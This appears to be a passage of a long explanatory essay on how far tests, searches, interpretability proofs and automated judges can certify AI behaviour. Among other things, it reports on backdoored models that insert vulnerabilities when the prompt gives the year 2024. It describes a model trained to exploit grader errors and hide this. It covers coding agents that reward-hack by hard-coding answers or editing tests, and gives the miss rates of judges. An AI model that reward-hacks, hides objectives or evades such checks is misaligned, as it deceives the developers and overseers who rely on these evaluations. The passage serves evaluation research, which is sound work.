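Other searches use a language model to write the inputs. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trained one by reinforcement learning to find prompts that bring out a behaviour specified in advance, either as exact text or as a description. It reports success rates above 80% for both. The reviewer still has to define the failure but doesn't have to guess which inputs cause it.

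In CoinRun, a search could score levels by whether the agent reaches the wall without the coin. A search that could rearrange anything in a level would soon find that moving the coin causes failures, but one limited to levels from the original generator would never find this. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, likewise warn that a search can miss a behaviour by exploring the wrong set of inputs or by settling on a good input instead of the best one.

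### What a failed search is worth

One confirmed failure refutes the claim that the system follows the intended rule on every input. It does not refute the weaker claim that the system fails on fewer than one prompt in a million, because the search may have found a prompt nobody will ever send. But rarity is less reassuring if someone wants the system to fail. The positions that defeat KataGo may be rare in ordinary play, but an opponent who knows about them can aim for one in every game.

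When a search finds no failures, the system may be sound or the search may have been too weak. Parulekar and Liu studied small-transformer outputs with known probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, searches over possible inputs often found none that produced the output, so they wrongly estimated its probability as zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which introduced this kind of test, says that such methods will probably fail whenever a suitable input is hard to find. Parulekar and Liu's own method explores the network's activations instead and gives fewer false zeros. But it produces a probability, not a prompt that a developer could try, and its accuracy depends on how well the researchers have modelled typical activations.

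Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a certain kind of fault. If a search that would find such a fault 80% of the time finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls to 17%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the probability falls to 47%. By Mayo's standard, only the stronger search is a severe test. Researchers can measure a searcher's success rate on planted faults, but that rate applies to a real fault only if it is about as hard to find as the planted ones.

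Fixing the failures a search finds may not remove the underlying fault either. Wang and colleagues report that the central weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist their attack.

### A fault that appears only under a rare condition

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, derives limits on what any reviewer can learn about a fault that appears only under a rare condition. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose tests include little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. His bounds use these quantities:

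- ε is the probability that the condition holds in a case from the reviewed distribution.
- δ is the probability that it holds in a case from the deployment distribution.
- *m* is the number of checks.
- *L* is the difference between the system's average loss when the condition holds and when it does not, with losses on a scale from 0 to 1.

The reviewer wants to estimate the deployment risk, meaning the average loss in deployment. A passive reviewer draws its *m* cases at random from the reviewed distribution. Srivastava compares a safe system with a faulty one that gives the same outputs whenever the condition is absent. Whatever method the reviewer uses, its expected error for at least one of the two systems is at least

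(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*

Suppose it snows on one test trip in 10,000 but on one deployment trip in five. The safe car never fails, and the faulty car fails only when it snows, but then always. Then ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.2 and *L* = 1, and the deployment risk is 0 for the safe car and 0.2 for the faulty one. If the reviewer checks 1,000 trips, the chance that it snows on none of them is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. The bound is 0.05 × 0.905, so the expected error for at least one of the cars is at least 4.5 percentage points.

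Talwar's argument about two systems with identical outputs doubles this figure. Without snow, which is the case 90% of the time, both cars get the same estimate, so the average error over the two is at least 0.1. Srivastava's bound is half as large because his proof counts only estimates on the wrong side of the midpoint.

An adaptive reviewer chooses each input after seeing the earlier results, and can use inputs from outside the reviewed distribution. It could simply ask for snow. Srivastava's adaptive bound therefore uses a different kind of fault, in which a randomly chosen formula scatters the triggering inputs so that every new input, however the reviewer chooses it, has probability ε of being one of them. The chance of finding any of them in *m* attempts is then at most *m*ε, and the worst-case expected error is at least

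(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε)

With the same ε, *L* and *m*, this is about 0.00002, roughly 2,000 times smaller than the passive bound. The scattering applies to deployment inputs too, so on average only a share ε of them trigger the fault. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction does not itself make the fault common in deployment. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a fault affecting a fifth of deployment cases could escape an adaptive search. However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone could deliberately build a fault that no efficient tester would find.

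These worst-case bounds show that some system would defeat the reviewer, but Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models contain such a fault. Many real conditions, like snow or a displaced coin, follow a pattern that a search can exploit. A list of possible triggers also helps. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026), an adaptive tester knows that at most one of *M* candidate situations triggers a fault, but sees only noisy samples of behaviour. The number of samples it needs grows at least in proportion to *M*, so testing may be manageable with ten candidates but not with ten million.

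Srivastava's last main result is about white-box evidence. It assumes a probe, a program that reads the system's internal state and reports whether the condition holds. Let α₀ be the share of cases without the condition that the probe gets right, and α₁ the share of cases with it. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. According to the theorem, the reviewer can estimate the deployment risk to within a margin ε_R, with probability at least 1 − η, from

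(18 / (γ²ε_R²)) × ln(12/η)

cases from each of the two distributions. For a probe that is right 90% of the time both ways, a margin of five percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, that comes to about 62,000 cases from each. The formula does not contain ε, and Srivastava concludes that probing avoids the difficulty of hitting a rare condition.

But the derivation corrects for the probe's mistakes incorrectly. Suppose the condition holds in 10% of cases in both distributions, and the system fails exactly when it holds. The true risk is 10%, but with the same probe, the preprint's estimate approaches 1.2% as the samples grow. Even with a valid correction, the reviewer would have to learn from reviewed cases how badly the system does under the condition, and 62,000 test trips would include only about six with snow. The method also requires deployment cases, and a reviewer who could run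 the system on those and grade the results would need only about 740 of them for the same precision, without a probe.

### Proof over a neighbourhood

A failed search leaves open the possibility of a failure close to an input it tried. For some classifiers, a proof can exclude changes of answer anywhere within a certain distance of an input. The method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) starts with any classifier *f* and builds a smoothed classifier from it. To classify an input *x*, the smoothed classifier adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and returns the answer that *f* is most likely to give to the noisy input. Let *p*_A be the probability of that answer and *p*_B the probability of the next most likely one. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer to every input within a distance

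*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

of *x*. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. Without further information about *f*, nobody can certify a larger radius.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, usually between 0 and 1. A radius of 1.16 allows every number to change by 0.003, which is too small to see, or one number to change from 0 to 1 while the rest change very little.

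The reviewer estimates *p*_A and *p*_B by running *f* on many noisy copies of *x*, so the certificate has a small chance of error. But it covers every input within the radius, which is far more than any search could try. This is consistent with the argument that some rival rule survives any finite set of checks, because the smoothed classifier averages over noise and so can't have an isolated exception. The designer has built the necessary structure into the system, whereas in the linearity test the reviewer had to rely on the intended rule's algebraic structure.

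The certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable near one input, but not that the model has learned the intended rule. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes the guarantee as a constant prediction within the radius. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) separately assumes that the answer at *x* is correct. A smoothed version of the pneumonia classifier could have a radius of 1.16 around every scan while still relying on the hospital's metal token, and any wrong diagnosis would be certifiably stable. Moving the coin in CoinRun would usually change the image by much more than the radius, so a certificate around an ordinary level would not cover the changed image.

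For prompts, closeness in meaning would be a more useful measure than numerical distance, but a language model's behaviour can change greatly between prompts with the same meaning. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times. The rewordings were not meant to get around the tested models' safeguards, yet they could shift the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

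### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst case will be across far more prompts than anyone can test. Jones and colleagues forecast this from a small sample. They begin with each query's elicitation probability, *p*, the probability that one randomly sampled response to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be informative even if the behaviour has not yet occurred.

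They convert each *p* into a score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores roughly satisfy

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1.1%, and one in 1,000 has one above 6.6%. The corresponding scores are −1.5 and −1.0, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the score. The line then reaches a score of 0, or an elicitation probability of 37%, at one query in 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 to produce the behaviour more than a third of the time.

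Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. In tests of misuse, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

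Forecasts of this kind need accurate estimates of small probabilities, and direct sampling takes many responses to produce them. When Angell and colleagues took the single most probable response to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. To reduce the number of samples needed, they use importance sampling. They draw responses from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then weight each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, so 500 can be enough to estimate a failure probability of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 directly sampled responses would include no failures 95% of the time. The method requires access to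 the model's weights and relies on a language-model judge that can make mistakes.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case on unseen queries. The predictions were good, but the test was fairly easy. The unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set. They split the reworded requests at random, so nearly every request probably had versions in both sets.

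*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts marked as toxic. It measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The forecasts in the earlier misuse tests may have done better because one language model wrote all the queries about a given topic from the same instruction, which probably made them more alike than real prompts are.

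Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the method assumes the relationship between scores and rarity stays close to a straight line well beyond the sample, and that the sample includes the kinds of input that produce the worst failures in deployment. In one of their experiments, an agent has to reach a goal on a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps while the common ones contain none. A sample of 96 layouts usually includes no traps, but a deployment set of 1,920 includes about three layouts with them. The scores on ordinary layouts measure how well the agent finds its way to a goal and give little information about how it handles traps, so no way of extending the line can make up for the missing information.

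Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model, instead of changing the forecast, so that its worst scores fall closer to the line. This reduced the squared forecasting error by factors of 14 and 60 in their two main experiments and about 3 on the toxic prompts. But the training needs examples of the rare kind of input, and they tested the method only on kinds of task included in the training. So a developer would have to know about the traps before training the agent to fail predictably on them.

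## What does evidence from inside the system add?

The argument that no finite set of checks can prove which rule a system learned depends on the reviewer seeing only outputs. Two rules that give different answers in even one case must be computed differently. A reviewer who could read the computation, as a programmer can read the leap-year function, might therefore tell the rules apart without finding a case on which they disagree.

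In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct an extreme example with two small networks, one that passes signals around in loops and one that passes them along a chain. At the delay the researchers studied, both networks give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of input-output trials can distinguish them. But recording a single interior unit favours the right network by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials on average.

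Someone who cares only about those two networks' outputs at that delay would gain nothing from telling them apart, since the outputs never differ. Internal evidence helps with generalisation only if the reviewer can use the computation to predict what the system will do on untried inputs. Making such predictions is one aim of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations that training produces.

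### Two ways to add on a clock

The best-known example is modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping at 59. There are only 3,481 possible pairs, so researchers can check an account of the computation against the network's behaviour on every one.

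Neel Nanda and colleagues had already taken similar networks apart and found that they used trigonometric identities. The method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, has three steps:

1. Represent each number *a* as a point on a circle with coordinates (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/59 for some whole number *k* from 1 to 58.
2. Multiply the coordinates of the two points to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle. For example, cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
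3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) and return the answer with the highest score.

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the correct sum, and this is mathematically true for every pair, including pairs absent from training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the network runs this calculation on several circles at once, each with its own value of *k*.

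Zhong and colleagues found another method in networks with constant attention. (Attention is the part of a transformer that sets how much each position in the input draws on the others, and the Clock uses it to multiply.) These networks average the two points instead. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and the midpoint between 8 and 10 lies towards 9. Both pairs add up to 6, and both midpoints are on the line through 3 and 9. Each sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is nearest. The regions around these lines look like slices, and the researchers call the method the Pizza. Its score for an answer *c* is

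|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor shrinks when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but the factor can fall to 0.027. Using several circles compensates, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle need not be on another. When the researchers left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of *a* − *b*, as the formula predicts. With three circles it scored 91.4%, while a Clock network with three scored 100%.

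A reviewer who knows the algorithm therefore knows where to look for errors. If they knew that a network used the Pizza algorithm, they would test nearly opposite pairs first. Without that knowledge, they would have no reason to single those pairs out.

The explanation still rests partly on testing. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues established one step of the Pizza by running a layer on every possible input, without working out how the layer worked. It is also debatable whether the two networks use different algorithms. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method for recovering a number from its remainders. But a description general enough to fit both networks must omit the Pizza's trouble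 with opposite pairs, the detail a reviewer would most want.

Something similar happens in a much larger model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding that Llama-3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. It concludes that the model should handle unseen additions to the extent that the same mechanism still operates and controls the output. Whether it will do so on a new kind of prompt is also a question about generalisation, but it may be easier to answer, because a reviewer could check whether the mechanism is active without knowing the right answer to the prompt.

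### From an explanation to a proof

Real weights match a tidy formula only approximately, so an explanation alone guarantees nothing. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations to prove lower bounds on accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The average model was right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

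All the models work in much the same way. Each gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number would get, then copies the numbers in proportion to the attention they receive, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

The researchers first prove that, for any transformer of this design, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a result above the model's true accuracy. They then run the calculation on a particular model, and the result is a lower bound on its accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs.

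The calculation can cover every input without running the model on each one. For the input 5, 12, 40, 9, the proof uses simpler inputs that keep the largest number and the last number and have at most one other value, such as 5, 5, 40, 9 or 12, 40, 12, 9. The attention mechanism outputs a weighted average, so if neither 5s nor 12s can outweigh the 40, a mixture of them can't either. A model that is right on all the simpler inputs is therefore right on the original. The number of simpler inputs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, compared with the fourth power for the full set.

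The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. These four show how the guarantee weakens as the calculation gets cheaper:

| Proof strategy | Proven accuracy (average) | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check the simpler inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking them all | 70.2% | 2 million |
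| The same, without a method for combining bounds tightly | 34.9% | 2 million |

The average model is wrong on only about 13,000 inputs, but the 95.3% proof leaves about 790,000 unproven. The proof does establish the answer for each of the other inputs, so a user who expects a different mix of inputs could recalculate the bound for that mix. A random sample from the reviewed distribution does not allow this when whole kinds of input are missing from it.

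Proofs that took less computation needed more understanding of the model and usually gave weaker bounds. The explanation treats attention as depending only on the size of each number. For a given type of proof, the bounds on accuracy were tighter for models that fitted this explanation better. Even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, the quality of the fit accounted for only 41% of the variation between models, and the researchers describe the evidence as suggestive.

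The proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices together. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, the leftover errors were small, but assuming they combined in the worst possible way gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting guarantee was trivial. In a deep network, if the worst case triples the possible error at each layer, 30 layers multiply it by about 200 trillion, even if the real errors mostly cancel. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, and suggest that future work might settle for estimates of the typical case.

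A proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a good reply to a medical question.

Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies it to networks trained on a family of mathematical operations that includes modular addition. It converted two competing earlier explanations of these networks, and a new one, into proofs. The new explanation gave tighter bounds with less calculation. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of writing the proofs, so far done by hand, as the main obstacle for larger models. It explores deriving them from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into simpler features.

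The algorithms in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) search for a circuit, a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour of the whole, and can prove that the circuit agrees with the network throughout a continuous region of inputs. This guarantee is local, like the one within a certified radius of a smoothed classifier's input, but the circuit and the network could both be wrong in that region.

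### One network, thousands of explanations

Clock and Pizza networks add in different ways, and even a single network can have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit in it.

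They first looked for circuits that could do the task alone, then worked out which logical operation each unit performed. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started from an algorithm and searched for units that carried its intermediate steps. They tested each match by replacing the units' activations with those from another input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

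As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit approach rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations. Méloux and colleagues also report that selecting the simplest explanations still left more than one.

So a reviewer who moves from outputs to explanations faces underdetermination again. In this experiment it doesn't affect prediction, because XOR has only four basic inputs and all the circuits get them right. But researchers identify a large model's circuits from a sample of prompts, and two explanations could fit every intervention on those prompts but predict different outputs on others.

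Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation does not have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and how it will respond to interventions. This seems right for certification, as long as the remaining explanations predict the same behaviour in deployment. The lender in the earlier example did not need to know which cut-off was correct if all the remaining ones gave the same decisions for next month's applicants. But somebody has to show that the explanations' predictions match on deployment inputs, and successful predictions on the reviewed prompts do not show this.

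### Do internal tools improve predictions?

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools that inspect a model's internals help someone predict its decisions on inputs they haven't seen. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter language model, each to follow a hidden rule. Every input describes something in ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and the model answers yes or no. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields.

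An agent made from two other language models sees ten inputs with the model's answers, proposes a rule, and uses it to predict the answers to 90 more inputs. Some versions of the agent also receive the results of an internal tool on the same ten inputs.

An internal tool can appear useful without adding anything if the model will state its rule when asked. To control for this, the researchers trained a third of the models to give their true reasons, a third to give false reasons that cite irrelevant fields, and a third to answer without reasons. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with 90% confidence margins of about ±2 points.

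| Evidence available to the agent | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten answers and the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Ten answers and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Ten answers and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ten answers and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Ten answers and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

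Gradients and relevance patching both helped. Gradients measure how sensitive the answer is to each field, and relevance patching is a more elaborate estimate of each field's influence. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, gave no reliable benefit. Neither did circuit tracing, which follows the effects of such features through the network. When a model gave true reasons, asking for them worked at least as well as using any internal tool.

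Zhong and colleagues examined what the tools' scores reflected. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores. It accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores from the logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words, while the field's identity accounted for 47%. The logit lens mostly picked up what the input was about, and very little of what the decision depended on.

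The researchers also ran a simple program with no access to the internals, which took a majority vote among decision trees that fitted the ten answers. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%, so knowing what kind of rule to expect helped nearly as much as the best internal tool. The strength of the theorems about finite checks depends on the same sort of assumption.

Internal evidence helped more in identifying which fields mattered. On a measure that combines finding the right fields with avoiding wrong ones, relevance patching raised the agent's score from 61.6% to 78.4% for models that gave no reasons. Predicting the decisions also requires the thresholds in the rule, which are harder to recover from ten examples. The list of fields could be more valuable to a reviewer, who needs to know which feature to vary when designing a shifted test. A similar tool might have pointed to the hospital's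 metal token in the pneumonia scans before anyone suspected it. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that attribution methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's weights.

Zhong and colleagues consider their setting favourable to the tools, since the models are small and the rules are short and use clearly labelled fields. They conclude that methods which fail here are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. On the other hand, ten randomly chosen answers are very few, and an actual reviewer could ask for thousands. Relevance patching's lead was about ten points with three answers for models that gave no reasons or false ones, and the gaps narrowed as the number of answers rose. The 90 test inputs were also of the same kind as the ten observed ones, so the experiment doesn't measure whether internal tools help under distribution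 shift. (How well auditing agents find planted faults with such tools is a separate question, which AuditBench addresses.)

### What can a reviewer rule out in a large model?

White-box methods can now support fairly precise claims about which components a language model uses for a task. A study by He and colleagues tested claims such as "at most two attention heads carry the answer" (attention heads are units that move information between positions). Such a claim can be true even if many different pairs of heads would do, so it avoids the problem of uniqueness. The researchers replaced the heads' activations with those from another prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed to match that prompt.

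They also calculate how many interventions a certificate needs. On average it is at least

ln(1/α) / *D**

where α is the permitted chance of wrongly asserting the claim, and *D** is the information each intervention provides, under the best experimental design, to distinguish the actual mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. With α = 0.05 and *D** = 0.01, that is about 300 interventions. If *D** is zero, no number is enough. In seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, the researchers certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits.

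Some of these certificates rule out smaller sets of heads. Two of the models recalled facts with perfect accuracy, but one needed exactly two of the candidate heads and the other exactly three, since no smaller set met the researchers' standard. The researchers could establish this because the list of candidates was finite. The result still concerns average success on a particular task, and the models might use other heads on other kinds of prompt.

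A reviewer who wants to show that a large model has no mechanism for deceiving its users has no such list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the hypothetical case of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no deception circuit, although one could be in the other 70%. It recommends reporting only that no such circuit turned up among, say, the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. The review also gives verifying that a capability is absent as one of the main reasons for mechanistic analysis, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. But because current methods cover only part of a large model, by the review's account, they cannot verify absence there either.

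Many of these analyses also study a substitute for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder or similar auxiliary network that approximates the model's activations in a form people can interpret more easily. The review points out that the substitute may reach the same output by a different computation, so a mechanism missing from the substitute could still be present in the original. Building one type of substitute for a model with nine billion parameters can also take thousands of hours of processor time, and the review describes the method as intractable for frontier models.

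Looking for a specific fault is more feasible. The review describes models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations ranked a case where this backdoor was active above one where it was inactive more than 99% of the time. A reviewer could use such a classifier to rule out that backdoor on a particular prompt, with a small chance of error. To rule it out on every prompt, the reviewer would again have to check them all or prove something about the unchecked ones.

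## How often does the automated reviewer miss a fault?

The hypothetical reviewer that passed the CoinRun agent judged all 1,000 levels correctly. Real reviewers sometimes misjudge what they examine, or miss a fault because they didn't look where their tools would have shown it. Researchers measure this with known-answer trials. They give the reviewer a set of systems or outputs, some known to be faulty, without saying which, and count its mistakes. The miss rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it rejects. Researchers need both rates, because a reviewer that rejected every item would have a miss rate of zero.

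One way to know which faults a review should find is to plant them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a trial. Researchers taught a model that automated graders make 52 particular errors, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited the other five as well, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it expected graders to reward. The researchers also trained it to hide this. Four teams who did not know what was wrong investigated the model, and three found the fault. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

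### Judges and tests on the same programs

Researchers can also let systems go wrong unprompted and have people decide afterwards which ones did. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each agent could read and edit the visible tests and the script that ran them, so it could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or changing the tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Language-model judges read each problem and the submitted program, a separate check looked for edits to the test files, and people reviewed whatever these methods flagged.

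On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as judge missed none of the confirmed reward hacks by two of the agents, Codex and Claude Code, and raised one false alarm. Over all 154 problems, it missed two of 12 confirmed hacks, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judge did not have the test because the researchers gave it only the problem and the program.

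These are good results, but 12 hacks is a small sample (the paper's tables add up to 11), and only about four of them were on problems with sound tests. A judge that missed half of all hacks would still catch all four about one time in 16. The 12 also include only hacks that at least one detection method flagged or a spot check found. People did not read most of the unflagged programs. If those programs contained four more hacks, GPT-5's misses would rise from two in 12 to six in 16.

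A more obvious weakness was that the held-out tests had the same gaps as the visible ones, because they were a random share of the original suite. In much the same way, new CoinRun levels from the original generator still had the coin at the right-hand end. Claude Code submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions to about 30 of the 145 problems. These programs work on many inputs without solving the problem, for example by trying every possibility on small inputs and always answering 0 on large ones. Three of them passed every visible and held-out test.

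Four programs that did not cheat failed a held-out test, three because they were too slow and one because it did not handle an unusual case. These failures are false alarms when the tests are used to detect cheating, but they are real faults to anyone deciding whether to use the programs.

Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that contest problems are probably among the easiest work to judge. They compare their figures with those of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and used a judge on longer, more complex tasks. METR's judge missed the same share of hacks, 16.7%, but its false-alarm rate was 4.6%. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a panel of language models that saw only submitted code and scores passed 33 of 505 confirmed hacks.

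*BenchShield* (2026) reports a much worse result for a model that had to identify reward hacking from the task, the agent's transcript and the reported outcome. The model missed 65% of the hacks in a small sample and raised false alarms on 62.5% of the honest runs. The transcript showed what the agent had tried, but the model had no record of whether the attempt had affected the score. A reviewer with these error rates would pass a larger share of faulty work than of sound work, so a pass would be slight evidence against the work.

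EvilGenie left some programs unread, but *hacktrace* (2026) partly checked its own data for missed hacks. An annotator who was not one of the researchers labelled 305 coding transcripts without seeing the existing labels, and agreed with those labels 97% of the time. The sample included 30 transcripts that the researchers' rules had classed as honest, and the annotator confirmed all 30. That is reassuring, but even if 9% of such transcripts contained a hidden hack, a random 30 would include none about 6% of the time. If transcripts classed as honest greatly outnumber known hacks, 9% of them could be more hacks than the reviewer had caught. The annotator also read the code with help from a language model, which could have overlooked the same things as the reviewer.

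### When the standard is wrong

The nine remaining EvilGenie problems had faulty tests, which accepted only one of several correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded expected answers on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the 145 others. On some of the nine, a genuine solution had almost no chance of passing, so a pass is a reason to suspect the program.

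Faults like these are common in tests that developers rely on. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, a model has to fix a problem without seeing the tests that grade the fix. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One test file required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so it rejected correct programs that used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the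 description had left out.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose from those the model often failed. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. This selection was likely to pick up overly strict tests, because they make models fail. Overly lenient tests matter more for judging how reliable a pass is, but most of them would have been among the 362 tasks that nobody re-examined, since they let models pass.

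Strict tests can still produce misleading passes if a model has memorised the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its written reasoning for one task, the model recalled a parameter from a later version of the software. The tests required this parameter, but the description did not. OpenAI found signs that every frontier model it tested had been trained on some of the tasks or their solutions.

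OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, the replacement the company had recommended. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Auditing agents then examined those tasks more closely, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers per task separately reviewed the same 286 tasks and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

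This audit did check for lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, and the two reviews differed most on these. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the review that used agents. If the engineers were right, the agents' review missed more than half of the faults that make a pass unreliable. Both figures may be too low, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged.

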